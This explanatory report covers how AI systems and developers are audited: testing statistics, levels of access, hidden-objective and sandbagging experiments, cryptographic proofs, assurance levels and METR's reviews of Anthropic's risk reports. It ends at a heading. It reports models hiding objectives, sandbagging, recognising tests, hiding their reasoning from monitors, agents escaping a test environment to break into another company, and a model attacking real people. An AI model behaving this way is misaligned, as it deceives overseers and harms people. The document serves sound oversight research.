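More access to the model would not help much here. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used small neural networks as simulated auditors to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups for 1,650 small classifiers. They varied the auditors' level of access, number of queries and size. With a reasonably large auditing network, extra queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the classifiers' internals cut it by only 0.01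 to 0.03. The gap is the difference between two averages of the outputs, so the outputs already contain the information an auditor needs. The classifiers were simple and the data artificial, but the same reasoning applies to an impact ratio.

The interval accounts only for chance variation. It does not account for missing records or changes in who applies, and it does not show why the model passes fewer women. A tool with a ratio near 1 could still select people using bad criteria.

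### How many clean tests a rare failure needs

Selection happens with every application, but many safety claims are about events that should almost never happen. Suppose a pharmacy chain wants evidence that its chatbot recommends a dangerous dose in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations. The rule the retailer's auditors used for clean samples also applies here, so the upper limit on the rate is about 3 divided by the number of tests. The pharmacy therefore needs about 30,000 tests with no dangerous answers. If there is one, it needs about 47,000 tests in total.

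A smaller test can easily seem like stronger evidence than it is. If the true rate of dangerous answers were 1 in 10,000, a run of 1,000 tests would find none nine times in ten, yet that result would only support an upper limit of about 3 in 1,000. Even after the full 30,000 tests, a chatbot that handles a million conversations a year could give almost 100 dangerous answers and stay within the limit.

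The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the conversations the pharmacy cares about, which is not true of tests that auditors write themselves. If the chatbot fails only when customers mix two languages, 30,000 tests in English without a failure provide no evidence about that problem. Rewording 300 questions a hundred times each also produces 30,000 tests, but they may provide little more evidence than 300 tests would, because the answers to near-identical questions tend to be right or wrong together.

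People who attack a system keep trying inputs until one works, rather than choosing them at random. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that, without further assumptions, an auditor cannot guarantee how a black-box system will behave from any finite number of queries. Ordinary test sets are especially poor at finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour.

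Another AI model often grades the 30,000 answers. If it misses half of the dangerous ones, 30,000 apparently clean tests support an upper limit of only 1 in 5,000 on the rate of dangerous answers. Auditors can estimate the grader's miss rate by mixing in answers known to be dangerous and counting how many it catches.

Auditors can also search for failures as an attacker would. A successful attack shows that a failure is possible, but not how often customers will encounter it. If the search finds nothing, that shows only that these testers did not find a failure with the tools and time they had. A good report gives the failure rate in a random sample separately from the results of the search, because neither can replace the other.

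### What deeper access adds

Casper and colleagues wrote at a time when, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of leading models had mostly worked through queries alone. They divided access into four main kinds:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test sets and attacks by trial and error |
| Grey-box | Some internals, such as the probability of each word | More efficient searches for failures |
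| White-box | All the model's parameters and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, study of how the model works, tests for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents and the developer's own test results | Tracing failures to their causes and choosing better tests |

An auditor with only black-box access cannot tell which part of a system produced an answer. When the pharmacy's chatbot refuses to discuss an overdose, the model itself may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may have blocked the question. The difference matters because someone who steals the model could run it without the filter. An auditor who can retrain the model can also check whether the developer removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. Casper and colleagues cite several studies in which retraining on a small number of harmful examples almost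 entirely undid a language model's safety measures.

Access to a model's internals can also help show that something is absent, which is difficult with queries. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a chatbot adjusts its answers to flatter a user's political views. Using queries alone, the auditor can only collect answers and look for a pattern, but access to internals also allows the auditor to train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the model's internal activity whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model probably does not represent the information it would need to flatter the user. This is stronger evidence than queries provide, but it is not proof, because a better probe might succeed.

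An auditor with access to training data and records can explain problems that tests only detect. Researchers who examined widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. The auditor can also check whether the data contained the test questions. If it did, a high score may reflect memory more than ability. Knowing which tests the developer has already run lets the auditor focus limited time on what hasn't been tested.

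Investigators who have an AI system's records but cannot query the system can study what it did, but cannot test directly whether it would do it again. In 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only external investigation, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on seven agreed questions. They could examine records of what had happened but could not query the main model involved.

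Companies have resisted giving auditors more access. While lobbying the EU on a draft of the AI Act in 2021, Google argued that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as input and output testing. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) makes a more modest case, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Queries give concrete evidence about the specific system, and auditors can use them without knowing how it works. The paper also describes the results as guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice, but that holds only if neither the system nor its owner treats a test differently from ordinary use.

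Gomez and colleagues warn that wider access to a leading model's parameters, even among the company's own auditors, could lead to leaks and catastrophic misuse. One compromise is for auditors to develop their tests on a mock version of the model and have the company run them on the real one. The auditors then never hold the parameters, but they have to trust the company to run the tests faithfully.

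### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers can measure how well auditing works by hiding something in a model and asking auditors to find it. In the best-known experiment, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models, which developers often use to score a language model's answers during training. They also trained it not to reveal this objective. Teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model by testing its behaviour, studying its internals and analysing its training data.

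*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of four auditing teams in an experiment succeeded. The team that failed could only query the model, as a customer would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) attributes the successes largely to samples of the training data. But the unsuccessful team lacked both the data and the model's internals, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. One failure among four teams is also little evidence of how often auditors with so little access would fail.

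Human teams are expensive, and they cannot repeat the exercise once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and trained each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some gave only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but behaved normally with everyone else. Others subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers also trained the models not to confess. The agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

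With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The best tool, which needed only black-box access, raised this to 58.0 per cent. It used a second AI model to write many different pieces of text, which the target model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that read or changed the model's internals did worse than the best black-box tools. One of them, meant to push models towards honesty, reduced the success rate to 22.3 per cent, partly because models then reported faults they did not have, which misled the agent.

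Access to a model's internals did help the agent identify some behaviours. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent identified this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a tool that picks out concepts active inside the model. Yet two of the black-box tools led it to the answer in 15 of 16 runs.

Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the target model. Across all the tools, the agent's success rate averaged 51.3 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22.2 per cent on the hardest. On the hardest group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor of a real product does not know which of these groups the product resembles.

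These results are consistent with the earlier experiment, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not give their agent the training data. They also expect more capable agents to make better use of the tools, and Haiku 4.5 is a small model by late 2026 standards. But a behaviour that researchers implant may be easier to find than one that emerges by itself. For now, a search that finds no hidden objective is weak evidence that none exists. Even with the best tool and ten guesses, the agent missed the implanted behaviour in 42 per cent of runs.

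Auditors can also wrongly flag harmless models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, on sandbagging, in which a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two of them underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers, and classified only one model correctly. It missed one sandbagger and flagged all three harmless models as sandbaggers.

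The auditing team then got another 80 person-hours and permission to retrain the models. It classified two of the five correctly, still slightly worse than chance. But after training on a single correct answer to a test question, every sandbagging model performed at its full ability. Some harmless models also improved, so the method was better at removing sandbagging than at diagnosing it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use it before they measure dangerous abilities. The experiment had only one auditing team and a few models, so it cannot give a general detection rate.

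Lie detectors that read a model's internals have a similar weakness. Goyal and colleagues trained probes to separate lies from honest replies in four language models, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With full access and the most data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds. An auditor who reports that a lie detector found nothing should therefore state which kinds of lie it was trained on.

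### When the system or its owner recognises a test

In the sandbagging experiment, a password controlled whether a model performed well. In a real audit, any sign of a test, such as an unusually neat scenario or a request from the auditor's account, could similarly affect a model's performance.

The owner can exploit such signs. A company that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Goyal and colleagues simulated a simpler trick, in which the developer returned the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor had sent. Simulated auditors who saw only the model's yes-or-no decision did no better than guessing, however many queries they made. On the same scale from 0.5 to 1, seeing the raw score behind each decision improved detection by 0.08 on average, and seeing the model's internal layers added about another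 0.11. A consistent set of internal values is harder to fake than a single answer. Deeper access therefore matters more when the auditor has reason to distrust the owner than when the task is to measure an impact ratio.

A model can also react to being tested when nobody planned for it to. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, meaning a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it.

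The 96 per cent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it suspected a test. The model may have considered the possibility and rejected it, or it may be just as suspicious with real users. But a clean result supports a claim about ordinary use only if suspicion does not affect behaviour or is equally common in ordinary use, and auditors usually do not know whether either condition holds.

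Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 tests and finds no failures, but the model identifies 96 per cent of them as possible tests. On the pessimistic assumption that its behaviour in those cases reveals nothing about its behaviour otherwise, only the remaining 40 count as evidence. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.3 per cent to 7.2 per cent. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000, the auditor would need about 750,000 tests without a failure instead of 30,000. Even that assumes the cases the model does not identify as possible tests are typical of real use, when they may just be the simplest ones.

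Anthropic has published figures on how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses an automated audit in which an investigator with access to the model's internals reviewed each transcript. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 internally treated the situation as a test and this affected a substantive choice. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36 per cent. The post's objection is that Anthropic says little about whether these choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers know that the results may be off but cannot correct them.

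Auditors cannot rely on a model's written reasoning to show whether it has recognised a test, because it may do so without mentioning it. AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working, including some that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models could manage only problems that would take about six minutes. 凤凰网科技 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning after being told about a monitor.

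Bad behaviour in a test is strong evidence of a fault, even if the model suspects that the situation is artificial. In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking skills, Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a fault, regardless of the model's reasoning about simulations.

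Auditors can make tests harder for a model to distinguish from real use by building them from real conversations. They can also report results separately for cases with and without signs that the model treated the case as a possible test, to show whether its behaviour differs. If almost every test produces these signs, auditors will need more evidence from real use.

### Proving that the audited model is the deployed one

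A sound test is of little use to customers if the company then gives them a different model. Auditors often have to take the company's word that customers get the model that was tested. Cryptography offers a way to check this without making the model public.

The company first calculates a short code, called a commitment, from the model's parameters. Outsiders cannot work out the parameters from the code, and the company cannot later produce a different model that matches it. The company can then use zero-knowledge proofs to show others that a statement about the committed model is true without revealing anything else about it.

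*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) gives the example of an insurance company that uses a model to approve or deny claims. An auditor wants to check the model's accuracy on data of the auditor's choosing, but the insurer wants to keep the model secret. A full check could work like this:

1. The insurer publishes a commitment to its model.
2. The auditor chooses a set of test claims and sends them to the insurer.
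3. The insurer returns the model's decisions, with a proof that the committed model produced them.
4. Once the model is in use, the insurer attaches a similar proof to each real decision, and the auditor or the customer checks it against the original commitment.

The order matters because an insurer that saw the test claims before making its commitment could train a model to do well on those particular claims. Without the last step, the proofs would show that some model passed the test, but not that customers are getting that model.

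Such proofs take a lot of computing. *FairZK* (2025) presents a system that proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. It saved time by calculating limits on unfairness from the parameters and summary information about the inputs, without running the model on a particular dataset. The Llama models in the hidden-behaviour experiment have 70 billion parameters, about 1,500 times as many. For a model of that size, a company could instead let an inspector compare the code of the audited model with that of the model on its servers. This takes less computing, but outsiders have to trust the inspector, who sees only the servers the company reveals.

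A valid proof covers only the statement it was built to prove. If the insurer proves that its model decided 950 of 1,000 test claims correctly, the 95% accuracy estimate is still subject to the usual sampling error, and next year's claims may differ from the test claims. The proof also cannot establish that the "correct" decisions in the test data were fair, or that staff enter claims accurately and follow the model's decisions.

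If a commitment covers only the parameters, a developer can change a chatbot's behaviour considerably by rewriting its standing instructions or removing a filter, and the code will still match. The commitment would need to cover those parts too. Any later update to a committed part, however minor, produces a new code, so customers can tell that they no longer have the audited version, but not whether the change matters.

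A model that recognises tests could behave well for the auditor and badly for customers. Cryptography cannot solve this problem, because a valid proof that both used the same model does not show that it behaved the same way for both.

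## What an auditor can and cannot verify about an organisation

An insurer could prove that its customers get the same model the auditor tested and still ignore its own rules on when to withdraw that model. To find out whether an organisation follows its rules, auditors have to examine its people, records and decisions. They can check some claims quickly, but they can never fully confirm others.

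### Six kinds of claim

Suppose an AI developer makes these claims about itself:

| Claim | Example | Best available evidence | How far an auditor can confirm it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A document exists | "Our board has approved a safety policy" | The policy, its version history and the board's minutes | Almost completely |
| A control operated over a period | "Every release this year passed a safety review" | A random sample of releases, with some of the reviews repeated | To within a known sampling error, if the list of releases is complete |
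| The records are complete | "Our log contains every serious incident" | A comparison with records kept by other people or systems | An auditor can find gaps but cannot prove there are none |
| The control is adequate to the risk | "Our monitoring would catch a model that sabotaged our research" | Realistic attacks on the control, judged against a limit set beforehand | Partly, and only for threats that someone thought to test |
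| Staff can raise concerns freely | "Nobody here would suffer for reporting a problem" | Confidential interviews with staff the auditor picked, and the later careers of people who complained | Weakly |
| Future conduct will match the policy | "We will pause if a model becomes too dangerous" | The company's behaviour when following the policy was expensive | Not at all, though past behaviour and incentives give some indication |

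Outsiders usually care most about the claims that auditors can verify with less confidence. A hospital that relies on a developer's model, for example, has little use for proof that a policy exists, but wants to know whether the developer will follow it under pressure. A reader should therefore check which kind of claim each audit conclusion concerns.

### Paperwork and practice at Equifax

The Equifax breach of 2017 involved several of these claims. The company had a written policy that gave staff 48 hours to install critical security updates. In March 2017 the US government warned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, a widely used piece of web software, and Equifax's security team passed the warning on. But nobody updated the website where customers disputed entries in their credit files, and the company's scans failed to detect the flaw there. Attackers got in through that website in May.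 Equifax noticed only in late July, and the breach exposed the personal data of about 147 million people.

Equifax had a policy on software updates, so an auditor who checked only for a policy would have passed it. Equifax's own auditors checked further in 2015 and found more than 8,500 known vulnerabilities with overdue fixes, according to a US Senate subcommittee that investigated the company's data breach. The subcommittee also found that Equifax lacked a complete list of its computer systems. An auditor who samples from an incomplete list cannot pick a system that isn't on it.

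### Why complete records are hard to confirm

Confirming that records are complete is harder than confirming that something exists, because the auditor has to rule out everything that might be missing rather than find one example. An auditor could trace all 40 entries in an incident log and find them all accurate, but learn nothing about the incidents that nobody logged.

To find incidents missing from the log, an auditor can start from a different source and check it against the log. Suppose customer complaints describe 30 serious incidents, and 24 of them, or 80 per cent, are in the log. If the log contains the same share of all incidents, its 40 entries imply a total of about 50. About ten are therefore missing, of which six appear in the complaints and roughly four in neither source. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. It assumes that the two sources miss incidents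 independently of each other. If a model fails only when used inside the company, customers will never complain about it, so the estimate could be far too low.

Even an honest company may not know whether its answers are complete. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) contains an example. Developers often read a model's written reasoning for signs of bad intentions. This works less well if training has rewarded or punished the reasoning itself, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks harmless. Anthropic first told METR that it had done a negligible amount of such training. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

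Developers also run many models at once, including research models, previews for partners and versions for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues use the term "portfolio blindness" for an audit that examines the best-known model and misses a riskier one elsewhere in the company. An auditor could check whether a developer has disclosed all its models by comparing the list with records of the computing power it has used. Training a large model takes a great many chips for a long time. If the disclosed projects account for all the developer's chips, it probably has not trained another large model in secret. But Brundage and colleagues consider this check technically difficult, and expect most auditors to take a company's figures on trust for now. METR had to do so in 2025, when it could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into its newer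 model.

### Why adequacy is a matter of judgement

To judge whether a control is adequate, an auditor has to know what could go wrong, how well the control would work if it did, and how much remaining risk is acceptable. A bank can judge its fraud controls using decades of loss records, but no such record exists for AI systems that try to escape human control.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety. AI companies do not make standardised claims about the risk that a model would try to undermine human control, which would allow others to clearly confirm or refute them, and there are no settled methods for measuring that risk. Companies do publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to do well on them.

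Even a well-run test may measure the wrong thing. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of advanced AI, gives the example of a test of knowledge about pathogens. A high score may reflect a general grasp of microbiology more than an ability to make a weapon. An auditor who only reran the test would get the same score and might confirm a mistaken conclusion.

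Auditors can check whether the evidence supports the company's conclusion, point out threats the company left out, and ask what result would have changed that conclusion. But they should present their findings as expert opinion, because another competent auditor could look at the same evidence and disagree.

### Silence from staff and promises about the future

During its 2025 review, METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk report or the work behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies covered the report, and that it had received no reports of breaches of its safety policy related to sabotage. The lack of reports could mean that nothing was wrong or that staff were afraid to speak.

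To get better evidence, METR asked Anthropic to let employees see the company's written answers to its questions, so that anyone who knew an answer was false could object. It also asked to interview employees who had not seen the answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one employee, whose account was broadly consistent with the company's answers. One interview can expose a false statement, but it is very weak evidence that a whole workforce feels free to speak. To find out whether it does, an auditor would need to choose interviewees from the full staff list and include some former employees.

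An auditor cannot observe a company's future conduct, and can only examine how the company behaved when compliance worked against its interests, who can rewrite the policy, and who decides whether its conditions have been met. The last of these is easy to overlook, but a promise to act at a threshold is worth less if the company alone decides when it has reached it. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, for example, covered the danger that AI could automate research and development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

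### When a conclusion expires

An auditor's conclusion about an organisation applies to the period and conditions the auditor examined. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models, and states that it does not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a newer and more capable model. Even when it was published, the review was not evidence about Anthropic's models in general.

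Reviews also take time. Anthropic's August 2026 report described the situation as of 15 July, and METR published its review of the research section on 5 November, 113 days later. At the estimated rate of one major release about every 110 days, a reader could have expected another new model by then.

Smaller changes, such as a looser filter or a new tool for the same model, can also make a finding out of date. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when one of those assumptions stops holding. This is better than a fixed term, such as a certificate has, because an important change may come in the first week.

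Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 did something similar by listing conditions under which its conclusion would also hold for later models. METR asked for one more condition in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), that no other major AI developer uses a Claude model at scale. Another developer might have weaker safeguards, which would give the model more opportunities for sabotage. Outsiders could watch for some breaches without access to Anthropic.

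### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues proposed their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to tell readers how much confidence an audit of a leading developer supports. The levels differ mainly in what the auditor can see and what the auditor has to assume:

| Level | Time and access | Reliance on company statements | What it can establish about deception | Expected readiness |
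|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months. Queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Heavy. Auditors take most statements at face value | Cannot detect intentional concealment | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months. Some model internals, samples of training logs, safety documents and interviews across the company | Lower. Auditors mostly use direct evidence but assume that their samples are representative | Can catch selective reporting of results, but not long-running concealment or sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
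| AAL-3, high | Several years. All models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Low. Auditors assume that the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Can catch most concealment, but not collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous. Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Minimal | Can catch deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs, unless it uses unknown techniques | Possibly late 2027 |

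The researchers recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their cost estimates, which they call very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for an AAL-1 audit, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels.

At AAL-1, auditors might report that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might report that they repeated the company's own tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Both findings could be true even if the company had hidden a more dangerous model, because auditors don't have enough access to look for one systematically until AAL-3. An audit at either of the lower levels therefore gives little reassurance to someone who suspects a developer of lying.

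The levels describe what auditors should be able to detect. Nobody has yet measured whether auditors do detect it, for example by hiding a project inside a company and seeing which audits find it. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields.

### Why the highest levels are out of reach

AAL-3 needs logs that prove which training runs used which chips, automatic detection of undisclosed changes, and auditors who stay for years. It also needs institutions that do not exist yet, such as a body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit itself, and a funder other than the audited company. Brundage and colleagues wrote that AAL-3 appeared very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible with the technology of the time. The dates in the table depend on large investments starting soon.

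AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties. Inspectors would take apart samples of chips to look for tampering, visit data centres at short notice and offer rewards to insiders who report hidden computing power. Governments would probably have to take part, because such an audit might need enforcement powers and access to national security information. The researchers think this level may be needed to verify an AI safety agreement between the United States and China.

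They urged leading companies to start pilots. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the closest thing to a pilot so far, an arrangement that gives a team from METR "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a place to work in Anthropic's offices and the use of internal tools. Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

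This tests whether outsiders can work inside a developer, which any AAL-3 audit would require. But an AAL-3 auditor could examine whatever they liked, which employees normally cannot do. An AAL-3 audit would also need years of continuous monitoring, reliable accounts of computing power and an overseer with access to the full reports.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic's reports on the dangers of its own models have given outsiders a chance to examine a developer's whole argument for safety. The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was a practice run. It concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk that the company's models would take harmful actions of their own that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

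METR spent about two months reviewing drafts. It saw the unredacted text, an internal critique and samples of test data. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions on which METR's conclusions depended. For example, Anthropic had to state whether it had trained the model in a way that quietly reduced a dangerous ability, and whether METR had enough access to get the model's best performance. Anthropic answered, but METR could not publish the answers and had few ways to check them beyond its follow-up questions and the single interview.

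METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that the model might have bad tendencies that never appeared in its written reasoning, though METR thought this unlikely. An earlier draft of the review listed 6 significant and 17 minor issues, and the published version listed 3 and 9, partly because Anthropic had revised its report. So the review improved Anthropic's argument, but part of METR's conclusion still depended on trusting Anthropic's statements. That puts the review closer to AAL-1 than to AAL-2, even though METR saw more documents than AAL-1 requires.

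METR's review of the Opus 4.6 report, from early 2026, was more critical. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to argue that the model was not yet capable enough to be dangerous. Three of them originally thought it likely that, with better tools, the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and two thought this was already possible. All five changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them, so in the final results none of the 16 believed the model could do this. METR pointed out that the follow-up may have pressured them.

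The survey could establish little. By the rule for clean samples, a result of 0 out of 16 is compatible with up to 17 per cent of staff disagreeing, even if the 16 had been a random sample. In the original answers, 5 of the 16, or 31 per cent, disagreed. METR recommended testing what the model can do instead, and a survey of opinions is a poor substitute for such tests.

METR also learned things that a reviewer who read only Anthropic's report would have missed. In one experiment, Anthropic had measured how well the model could carry out a suspicious task without attracting attention. The company told METR privately that the experiment had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. This slightly reduced METR's concern about the model, but made METR somewhat more inclined to expect undetected errors in other experiments.

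In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the evidence did not support the conclusion. Anthropic had counted one missing survey response as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field of research. A board member told only that METR agreed with the report would have missed the most important finding, that the report's own evidence was inadequate.

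*Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) points out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but had not used it. METR reviewed parts of the report anyway, under its own agreements with the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. The November review of the research section, by contrast, drew on a large amount of other confidential data.

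The terms of publication have also changed. Anthropic could veto the Opus 4.6 review and the one by Jurkovic and colleagues, although it made no redactions to the second and METR changed none of its conclusions. For the November reviews, Anthropic could redact confidential information, and METR could disclose that it had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. This is an improvement because readers can at least tell that something is missing.

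These reviews have caught weak arguments, a miscounted survey and an inaccurate answer. But they involve one evaluator and one company that chose to cooperate, so they cannot show how well an outside review would work if a developer had something to hide.

### How the industry sees outside assessment

The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and says it should complement a developer's internal work, not replace it. In its August 2025 report, the Forum says outsiders can check the developer's tests and reasoning, test the same claims with their own methods, or supply expertise and staff the developer lacks. Developers decide when and how deeply to involve them. If a model is far from any danger threshold, the Forum thinks a targeted check of the developer's own work may be enough.

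The Forum gives practical reasons for this caution. Few organisations can do the work well, and there are no technical standards to make their results comparable. Repeating a full set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require sensitive information. The models also respond differently from one run to the next, so no repetition will exactly match the original. Still, the Forum acknowledges that repeated tests often reveal errors in the original ones, or show that small changes in wording affect the result.

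Its approach is partly circular because a developer uses its own tests to decide whether a model is near a threshold. A company that underestimates its model will therefore also conclude that it needs less outside scrutiny. METR's doubts about Anthropic's early warning threshold suggest that outsiders and developers can disagree about whether a model is near a threshold.

Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. An auditor can confirm that a company signed, but not that it will give those evaluators enough access.

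### Does secrecy justify limited access?

Developers worry, with reason, that deep access will expose their trade secrets or the model itself. Brundage and colleagues cite at least two leading AI companies that have had research secrets stolen. Each auditor who holds confidential material is also another target for theft.

METR (2026) reported two security incidents that it treated as near misses. In March 2026, attackers stole a digital key that gave access to public AI models and used up a substantial amount of METR's credit. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that no sensitive information leaked in either incident, but it still spent more on security afterwards.

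Several safeguards reduce the risk:

- **Working inside the company.** Under Anthropic's new arrangement, METR's staff use company equipment, so less of the material has to leave the company's systems.
- **Limiting who knows what.** METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved learn about unreleased models, which they discuss under codenames.
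- **Separate teams.** Companies that negotiate a merger often let a "clean team" see the other side's secrets and keep its members away from decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.
- **Secure enclaves.** An auditor can run tests in a protected part of a chip that keeps the auditor's questions and the company's model hidden from each other. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

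The first three are ordinary practice in other industries, so secrecy is a weak reason to refuse an auditor access altogether. But when only a few people may see the evidence, fewer colleagues can challenge their reading of it. METR's 2025 review began with a small team, and Anthropic only later allowed the team to share information with the rest of METR's core staff.

Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to publication. In 2025 METR judged Anthropic's redactions to be fairly small and justified. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR counted five redacted passages, which had little influence on its conclusions. METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence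 that METR had found most informative, saying it was confidential and could have helped competitors develop AI faster.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions may well be sound, and Anthropic argues that secrecy is why it needs outside evaluators, who can see what the public cannot. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they cannot see it. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. A second evaluator, bound by the same confidentiality rules, could also examine the redacted evidence and publish only whether it reached the same conclusion.

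## Checklists and monitoring between audits

Between yearly audits, organisations can use checklists and monitoring to catch problems sooner. But the people responsible for the system usually run both, so neither is independent.

### What a checklist can do

Suppose a hospital wants to introduce a model that predicts which inpatients will deteriorate. Before launch, the project team goes through a checklist with items such as "We have tested the model on our own patients" and "A named doctor can switch it off". The checklist makes it harder for a busy team to forget a step. Reading it aloud can also give a junior nurse a chance to mention that nobody has tried the model on older patients. Afterwards, an auditor can see who confirmed each item and when.

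A tick does not show how well the team did the work. The team could tick the first item after testing the model on 20 patients or on 20,000. The list also covers only the risks its writers thought of. If it has no item about changes in laboratory equipment, the team can tick every item and still launch a model that fails when the laboratory buys a new analyser.

### The surgical checklist

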